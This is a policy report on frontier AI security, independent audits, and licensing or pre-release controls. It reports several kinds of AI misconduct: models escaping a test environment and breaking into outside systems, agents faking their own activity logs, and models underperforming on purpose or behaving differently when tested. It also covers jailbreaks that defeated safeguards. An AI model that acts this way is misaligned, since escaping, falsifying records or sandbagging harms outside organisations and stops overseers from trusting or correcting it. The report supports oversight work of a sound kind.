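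Isolation has to keep a model out of other organisations' systems as well as keep its weights in. In the incidents of summer 2026, models entered such systems, which a model can do without its weights leaving. The Code's sandbox measure is aimed at self-copying, so a signatory could satisfy it with an environment from which a model can still attack outsiders. Other parts of the Code require safeguards against cyber attacks and loss of control, but they don't set out how to isolate a test. The Accord directly addresses entry into outside systems, but it is voluntary.

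A more specific isolation rule could include these duties:

- The environment has no outside connection unless a named employee has approved it for that test.
- It contains no working passwords or keys for real systems.
- Before the test, staff who did not build the environment confirm that nothing inside it can reach an unapproved system.
- Monitoring runs outside the environment, where the model cannot alter it, and someone on duty can stop the test.
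- The company keeps a record of the checks, the approved connections and any alarms.

Strict isolation can make a test less informative. The EU Code requires evaluations to give a model tools that match those it is likely to have in normal use, which may include internet access. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. A realistic test may therefore give this version a wide range of tools.

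Developers can build imitation websites and company networks for such tests, but these cost money, and a model that recognises an imitation may behave differently. They can also start with isolated tests and add outside connections one at a time, under supervision. They would then learn about some abilities later, but that delay is reasonable if the model is already good at hacking.

### What strict security costs

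Strict security slows research, including safety research. In the SL5 draft, scientists who study how weights produce a model's behaviour must work inside the enclaves, where each new program needs testing and a signature before it can run. Approval could take longer than a short experiment itself.

A company bears the costs of security itself, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on security, which is a strong argument for a binding rule. But RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity the most. It makes sense to require the widely accepted measures first, and to pay for research and trials before making the disputed ones compulsory. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern security foundations are important. They also agreed on confidential computing, which protects weights in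 memory while a chip uses them, although it was not ready for production in 2024.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's security. Every outside evaluator with deep access to a model is another possible target, but a company can also use the need for secrecy to hide weak security. It could safely publish the class of attacker it plans for and the date of its last outside test, and give the details only to the regulator. The EU Code already requires an unredacted report to the AI Office, except where national security law demands redactions. These reports describe the defences of several leading developers, which would make the AI Office a target too, so it needs strong security of its own.

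### Open weights

Guarding copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. The EU Code's security duties for a model end when its weights can be downloaded, and SB 53's clause covers only unreleased weights. A developer can therefore end an expensive security duty by publishing its model, while a rival that keeps a similar model private must continue paying for security.

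The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than a model with public weights. One company's open release can thus remove the security duties for weaker models at other companies. This makes sense if a thief could download something at least as useful, but a private model may be weaker overall and still be better at biology or hacking. Comparing dangerous abilities separately would prevent a model from losing protection because of an open model that is better only at harmless tasks.

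The value of securing model weights also depends on the gap between private and open models. If open models match private ones within a few months, even perfect security delays wider access to dangerous abilities only by those months. Developers and governments could use that time to fix software flaws or prepare defences, but the delay may not justify the full cost of SL5. If the gap is several years, or if developers never release some abilities openly, strong security is worth much more.

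Open release has real benefits for models that pose little danger. Its supporters point out that it lets outside researchers inspect a model and makes users less dependent on a few companies. Publishing a dangerous model, however, gives every attacker the weights that security measures are supposed to protect. RAND recommends that developers consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access before they publish it. The EU Code addresses this question through its rules on acceptable risk, which apply before release, and lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safety measure.

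## Independent audits of developers

Most of the evidence for a developer's claims about its security or the safety of its models comes from its own staff. In an independent audit, outsiders use stated criteria to check whether these claims are true. An audit's value depends mainly on what the auditors can see and on who chooses and pays them.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

In an evaluation, a tester might ask a model to find flaws in a bank's software and record how often it succeeds. An auditor examining the developer's controls would check whether the developer ran that test on the version it released, whether anyone acted on the result, and whether staff are using a stronger model that nobody tested.

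Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate evaluation of one model can still give a false picture of the developer. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The best-known model is safe, but staff use a riskier one internally.
- The company changes the model's tools, filters or instructions after the test.
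- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but causes harm once it can carry out long chains of actions with other software.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that hold the weights are not.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He therefore has an interest in demand for audits, although he and his co-authors acknowledge that today's audits can establish little.

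### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company promises, as in the earlier example of human oversight, that no model can change its monitoring systems without an employee's approval. An audit of that promise could go through seven steps:

1. Criteria: The auditor sets out what would count as keeping the promise, such as approval before a change takes effect and reviewers who stop at least 99% of forbidden changes. Criteria can come from laws, technical standards or the company's own commitments.
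2. Scope: A contract names the models, systems and period that the audit covers, and anything it leaves out.
3. Access: The company provides logs, a test account and time with the reviewers. If it refuses something without a good reason, the auditor counts the refusal against it.
4. Testing: The auditor picks logged changes at random, traces each one to an approval, hides forbidden changes among ordinary ones, and asks reviewers how they decide.
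5. Findings: The company can correct factual errors in a draft. The auditor decides on the conclusions and records any objections.
6. Remedy: The company fixes the faults, and the auditor tests the control again.
7. Publication: The board receives the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Audit criteria are a weak point because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has written a detailed and generally accepted set for frontier AI. If auditors instead use the company's own framework, the audit is only as strict as that framework.

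A company can also weaken an audit by limiting its scope. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, the company let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. The news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

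The outside investigators' findings about the models may be entirely accurate, but they can't show whether the company acted properly. In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to let anyone in, and even this limited investigation showed outsiders that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

Audit findings also go out of date. A developer may change a model's settings within days but keep the same management structure for a year. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of management, extra reviews after a release or an incident, and automatic monitoring of fast-changing settings. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them changed. It is still unclear how large a change would have to be for a finding to lapse, since developers update their models far more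 often than manufacturers change an aircraft.

### What each kind of access shows

An auditor who can only query a model can prove that it has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. A more skilful tester might succeed, so the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

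| Access | What the auditor sees | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's answers to chosen inputs | The model can do what it did in the test | What better testing would bring out |
| Partial view ("grey-box") | Also the model's written reasoning, the probabilities of its outputs or some internal activity | Some signs of how it reached an answer, or that it is holding back | Abilities that leave no trace in the visible parts |
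| Weights and internals ("white-box") | All weights, internal activity and the model's design | Stronger tests for hidden abilities and behaviour | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Documents, staff and training records ("outside-the-box") | Logs, code, training data, decision records and interviews, and versions of the model without safeguards | Whether the company does what its policies promise | Anything the company withheld or falsified |

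Documents and interviews are useful even to an auditor who never sees the model's weights. An auditor could learn from them that managers had overruled the safety team, which could go unnoticed even in a close study of the model. The records could also confirm that the company had completed every required test, but an auditor with nothing else could not tell whether the tests were any good.

The faked logs at OpenAI add a difficulty that financial auditors don't have. A company may unknowingly give auditors a false record because a model altered it. Auditors of AI developers therefore need some records that the model could not have accessed, such as network traffic logged on a separate system.

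Outside evaluators had limited access to models when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the practice in January 2026. Most could only send queries, often for a few weeks or less before a release. They rarely saw model internals or training data, and companies often declined to promise not to train on the test questions. Companies also set low query limits, updated the model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

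### Four levels of assurance

Two companies can both say they "passed an independent audit" even if one gave the auditor three weeks of queries and the other opened its records for a year. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show such differences.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
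| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems in other areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any process | Most concealment, and large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
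| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level describes how much to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

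At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and an account of how the company uses its computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. AAL-4 is meant for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

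Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and called both dates uncertain.

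Judging by rough cost estimates, expense seems a weak objection to the lower audit levels. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of SB 53's duties, would spend about 0.1% of that revenue on an AAL-1 audit and 0.2% on a $1 million AAL-2 audit. The demand on the time of engineers who know the systems may be a greater burden.

### The Gujarat experiment

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

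The system already had strict safeguards on paper. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify an auditor for a false report. But plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state regulator. Their sample contained 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system, and the other 233 came under new rules:

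- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

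The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of readings for particles in smoke as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Under the new rules, they falsely reported about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

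Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise measurably. A likely explanation is that the regulator seldom cut off a plant's electricity or water unless pollution was far above the limit, so accurate reports mainly gave the dirtiest plants a reason to change their behaviour.

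The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the trial began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. Without backchecks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

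The finding about incentives should apply to AI better than the details of the scheme do. Pollution has a legal limit and is measured with a standard instrument, so two people can take the same reading ten days apart. Two AI testers may disagree about what to measure, and the model may have changed between their tests. Repeat checks are easier to apply to a developer's controls than to a model's abilities, because a second auditor can search again for unregistered copies of the weights or trace another sample of approvals.

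Random rechecks are also less likely to catch falsification when an auditor does few audits. If engineers recheck a random fifth of an auditor's readings and ten are falsified, the chance that they recheck at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An AI auditor might complete only two audits a year. Rechecking a fifth of all audits would then give a 36% chance of catching an auditor who falsified both. With so few developers, an overseer would need to recheck part of every audit, but the small number of audits also makes this feasible.

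### Lessons from financial audit

The United States has regulated financial auditors more strictly since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. The act put auditors of public companies under a non-profit oversight board that decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. It also restricted the other services auditors may sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues still knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

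The evidence on what the act achieved is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because no randomly chosen group of companies was exempt from the act. Brundage and colleagues write that conflicts of interest and box-ticking persisted after the reforms, and that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings did improve results in financial audits. The collapse of the payments company Wirecard is a further warning about auditors, but the company was German, so the case provides little evidence about the American act.

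AI regulators could copy several of these rules now. An oversight body could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their right to practise. Banning auditors from selling advice to the clients they audit would deal with a conflict Desai raises, in which a firm judges controls it helped to design. Requiring signatures would be easy and would make it harder for a well-known firm to lend its name to a subcontractor's work.

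Limits on an auditor's income from one client would be harder to copy from finance. Financial rules commonly treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the Accord's six signatories, in equal amounts, would earn almost 17% of its fees from each, so it would need other kinds of client to meet either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but that would also allow auditors to depend more on a single client.

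Changing who pays would address the conflict of interest more directly. They list insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and business customers as possible payers, and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reports, but only about losses they would cover, and a catastrophe could exceed any policy. A regulator-controlled fund that developers pay into is closest to what worked in Gujarat. The regulator should also assign the auditor, because a developer that chooses its own can still reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

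### What the law requires

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance with it. The state's Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit report. Developers would also have had to write their safety rules in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them, which would have made audits much easier.

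SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires disclosure instead of an audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and must summarise in its release reports how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and does not require an audit either.

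The EU Code is stricter about outside tests of models. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess systemic risks before release and must give outside evaluators access for monitoring afterwards. There are exceptions for models that are similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and for signatories that look for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow, and the AI Office has to judge whether a signatory's search was serious. Evaluators who test a model under these rules need not check whether the company follows its own procedures.

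| Rule | Outside check | Is the check compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly audit of compliance with the act | It would have been |
| SB 53 | Any that the developer chooses, with disclosure of the evaluators' part | No, only the disclosure |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| EU Code | Evaluation of systemic risks by independent experts | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
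| SB 813 (California, from January 2027) | Audit by a state-designated verifier | No |

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits. An audit might have prevented the break-ins by finding the flaw in OpenAI's test environment that let the models out, but a yearly audit could also have focused on something else. The stronger argument for audits is that the state could have obtained the report afterwards without the company's consent.

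In September 2026, twenty organisations asked the US Senate for auditing that is "both mandatory and conducted independently", in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Accord, by contrast, lets each signatory choose its external auditor.

### Private verifiers and the liability shield

Some lawmakers want the state to approve private verifiers and let developers hire them, a scheme similar to the one Hadfield and Clark proposed. Officials would then need less technical expertise. The dispute is mainly about what developers should get in return for taking part.

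The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as a defence in cases of injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, wanted companies to volunteer for a higher standard of care in exchange for some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

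Supporters of a liability shield can argue that a company which meets a demanding standard should be able to predict its legal liability, and that few companies would volunteer for a difficult audit without a reward. But someone injured by a certified model could lose a claim because a private firm, perhaps paid by the developer, had approved the model months earlier. The developer would then have less reason to fix dangers that the verifier had missed. Verifiers would also face more pressure to be lenient, since each certificate would be worth a great deal of money.

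A California Legislature analysis lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California as opponents of one version of SB 813. The law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 drops the liability shield. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can therefore treat a good audit as evidence of care and still find the developer liable.

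SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). But California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for designating verifiers. The agency must consider whether a verifier has technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. It must also set up procedures for suspending or removing verifiers. Developers may pay verifiers at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

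These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certification and could lose it. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to go easy on the developer. The agency could reduce the problem by rechecking verifiers' work, and the legislature could reduce it further by no longer letting developers choose their verifiers.

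Other states are considering similar schemes. The Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would have the state's attorney general license verification organisations.

### Objections to compulsory audits

There are too few auditors to examine every developer closely. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If a law required AAL-3 audits now, developers would probably get hurried audits that were AAL-3 in name only. This is a reason to start with the few largest developers and the lower levels. A lead auditor could bring in security firms, biologists and university researchers for particular parts, but would have to take responsibility for the whole audit.

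Small auditors may also fear lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue a non-profit with a tiny fraction of its money. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as injured people still have someone to sue.

Many controls can be audited without a mature science of AI. For example, an auditor can discover that 300 people are able to copy a model's weights when company policy allows 30, without understanding how the model reasons. Critics can fairly call tests of a model's abilities immature, because scores depend on the tester's skill and results from artificial tasks may not predict what happens in real use. It therefore makes sense to require audits of security, record-keeping and release decisions first, and to word conclusions about a model's abilities more cautiously.

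Trade secrets are a concern because an auditor may work for several rivals, but they are a better reason to control an auditor's access than to refuse it. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict rules. An AI auditor could work on the developer's premises, or split the task so that only two people see the training methods. Software can also let an auditor run private tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried such a system, but only on small models outside normal use.

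The most difficult objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of protecting safety tests against deception. With AI, the deception can come from the company, which might submit a safer version than the one it sells, or from the model itself.

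Auditors can check for deception by the company by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the one in use. They can also keep their test questions secret and plant marker text in them to check later whether the company trained on them. Deception by the model is harder to exclude. An auditor with deep access can retrain the model to perform as well as it can, look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, or compare its test behaviour with records of real use. None of these methods can yet prove that a capable model is not deliberately underperforming.

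An auditor can still check safeguards that do not depend on the model's honesty. A model with no working passwords and no connection to outside systems cannot use those systems, even if it hid its hacking ability by deliberately failing every test. The auditor can check this by inspecting the connections and trying the passwords. These checks are less useful after release, when customers connect the model to their own systems and the developer no longer controls everything the model can reach.

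## Licensing and the power to stop a release

In most countries, a developer may release a model even if an auditor has found that its safeguards are poor. Prior controls require a developer to take some step before it trains or releases a model, ranging from filling in a form to obtaining permission. The EU does not require permission, although the European Commission can order a model off the market after release. As of December 2026, US federal law did not require permission either.

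Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for such controls in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and that a model is hard to contain once people can use or copy it. They wanted governments to know which frontier models developers were building and to have the power to enforce safety standards. The strictest option they discussed was to require a licence to release such models, and perhaps to train them.

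### Five controls, from the weakest to the strongest

| Control | What the developer submits | Who decides, and by what test | Time allowed | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Details of the company and the model | An official checks that the entry is complete | Before release | The developer may release |
| Notice before training | Planned compute, site and purpose | Nobody has to approve, but officials can ask questions | In the EU, two weeks from knowing that a model will cross the compute line | Training goes ahead |
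| Government access | The model, sometimes with its weights | Government testers, with no pass mark | 21 or 45 days before release in two Senate bills | The developer may release when the period ends |
| Power to object | Test results and notice of the release | An official, who must find that a risk is too high | 90 days in a 2024 Senate bill | The developer may release |
| Licence | A full case that the risks are acceptable | An authority, which the case must satisfy | Set by the licensing law | The model stays unreleased |

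The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senator Mark Warner, includes both a registration requirement and an access requirement. A developer would have to enter each frontier model in a federal registry before offering it to the public. A developer could dispute whether its model must be registered, because the bill defines frontier models by dangerous abilities rather than compute. The bill's fine applies only to the access requirement, so a developer that failed to register would not face that fine.

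Notice before training gives officials time to check a developer's security before there are any weights to steal, but it does not by itself let them stop the training run. The EU's notification rule can provide such notice.

Under Warner's bill, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer guidance, which developers could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and points out that release would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing. A developer that withheld its model would have to pay at least $100,000 a day if it did not comply within seven days. Complying would mean both handing over the model and taking it off the market, which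 would be impossible if the developer had already published the weights.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is tougher on developers that refuse access. Anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and supply code, training data or weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark or deadline for the tests, so a developer that had supplied everything officials asked for could apparently release a model that did badly. The bill is partly a way to gather evidence for a licensing system, because within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent oversight that includes licensing requirements. The department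 would also develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), by the Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators, sets out a power to object in detail:

1. A new office in the Commerce Department designs an evaluation, and the developer runs it and sends in the results with notice of the planned release.
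2. The office may start a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
3. It may prohibit deployment if the developer has not done enough to reduce biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The evaluation compares the model with a baseline, meaning what a person could do without any such model.
4. It must explain a prohibition. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and each has its own 90-day limit.

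Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. However, the bill does not expressly require developers to wait for the review. Unless regulations added a waiting period, a developer could give notice and publish the weights the same day. Any power to object to a release needs a rule that developers must wait for the review.

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, whereas under a power to object, the developer can release it unless the regulator intervenes. If budget cuts left the regulator with no staff, licensing would stop every model and a power to object would let every model through. The burden of proof also differs, because a licence applicant must show that a risk is acceptable, while officials who object must show that it is too high. This matters a great deal for AI because often neither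 side can show much. These two rules matter more than the name of the system. A "licence" that takes effect automatically after 90 days is really a power to object, and an objection period that officials can extend without limit is close to a licence.

### Where the federal bills stand

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Romney's lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. Bills from the current Congress lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

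| Proposal | Control before release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romney and others, 2024 | Power to object | Lapsed |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Access on request, and no deployment without taking part | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, not passed |
| Warner, July 2026 | Registration and 21 days of access | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, not passed |
| Warner, September 2026 | 45 days of access and enforceable standards | Blocked on the Senate floor on 29 September |
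| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, 2026 | Power to block a release, with court review | Talks stalled in September, before any text was public |

Warner's September bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The reported terms do not have the board decide on each release, but if it enforces standards, it could perhaps stop a model that fails them.

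Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Warner's co-sponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for enormous stock-market launches would put safety ahead of their value to shareholders.

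Cruz was meanwhile negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms described by Reuters' sources. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

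The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The reported terms leave open whether a developer would have to wait for a decision and how much evidence the government would need in court. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

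Other bills would affect releases less directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, would license the outside assessors of developers. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that another House bill would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Members of both parties support stronger controls, and Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in September. But Solender also reports opposition from House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump, so even a bill that passed the Senate would be difficult to enact.

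### What government testers do now

Governments already test models before release, by agreement with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined later. The UK AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models but has no legal power to demand access to them.

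In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US testers tried publicly known ways of getting around its safeguards, and most of them worked. Anthropic released the model and did not need outside approval to do so. The release may have been reasonable, because other companies' models had the same weakness.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a White House arrangement under which developers may submit a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, according to King & Spalding. ArcaMax reports that a House draft from the same month would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis, but the center's task would be to develop "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards".

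The US government has also stopped models without having a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

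The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all restrictions four days later. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

The senators accepted that officials might have had real security concerns. They asked which standards and legal powers the administration was using, which officials decided, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. A licensing law would have to specify all of this. In June the government had a licensing authority's most drastic power, to shut down a model already in use, but almost none of the procedures such an authority would follow.

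### An imagined licence, from application to withdrawal

Suppose a country licenses both training and release, and a developer plans a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The country, its deadlines and all the results below are invented.

Sixty days before training, the developer applies for permission to start. It submits its compute estimate, the location of the data centre, a security plan and a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models. The authority hires a specialist to try to smuggle a dummy weights file out of the company, and the attempt fails. After 45 days the authority allows training on the condition that the developer stops halfway through to test the model's hacking ability.

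At that point the model breaks into 30% of the test systems, compared with a forecast of 15%. The authority has ten working days to respond. It lets training continue but forbids the developer to use the model on its own systems until the authority has reviewed the developer's monitoring.

The developer later applies to release the finished model. It submits its own test results, an outside evaluator's report, a safety case and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Government testers get the model for 45 days, along with a version that doesn't refuse requests. They find that an amateur can defeat the model's biology safeguards in two hours.

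On day 60 the authority refuses a licence and explains why. The developer adds another filter and limits advanced biology to customers whose identity it has checked. In a second review, the testers need 40 hours to get through. The authority grants a licence for twelve months, with these conditions:

- The developer offers the model only through its own servers and does not publish the weights.
- Only verified customers can use the advanced biology functions.
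- The developer applies for a new decision before it adds more than 5% to the training compute or lets the model control a new kind of outside system.
- Officials may inspect the servers and compare the weights with the fingerprint.

At renewal, the developer submits its records of misuse and of successful attempts to defeat the safeguards. Officials repeat the main tests with newer methods, because the same weights may be able to do more with better software around them. They then renew the licence for another year.

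Three months later, a university team finds a prompt that defeats both biology filters in minutes. The authority suspends the biology functions that day and leaves the rest of the service running. It must give written reasons within 48 hours, and the suspension ends after 14 days unless the authority holds a hearing. The developer's repair fails, so after the hearing the authority withdraws permission for those functions. The developer can appeal to a court, but the functions stay off during the appeal.

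Officials had no agreed technical test for most of the decisions in this example.

| Decision | Is there an agreed technical test? |
|---|---|
| Does the training run cross the compute threshold? | Yes, within a margin of error |
| Can an intruder or employee copy the weights? | Partly: a successful attempt proves a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove security |
| Is the forecast of abilities good enough to allow training? | No |
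| How much hacking ability is too much? | No |
| Did the model hide abilities during the tests? | No |
| Are 40 hours of resistance enough? | No |
| Has the developer changed so much that the old tests no longer apply? | No |
| Are the weights on the server the ones that officials tested? | Yes, by comparing fingerprints |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No, and this is also a political judgement |

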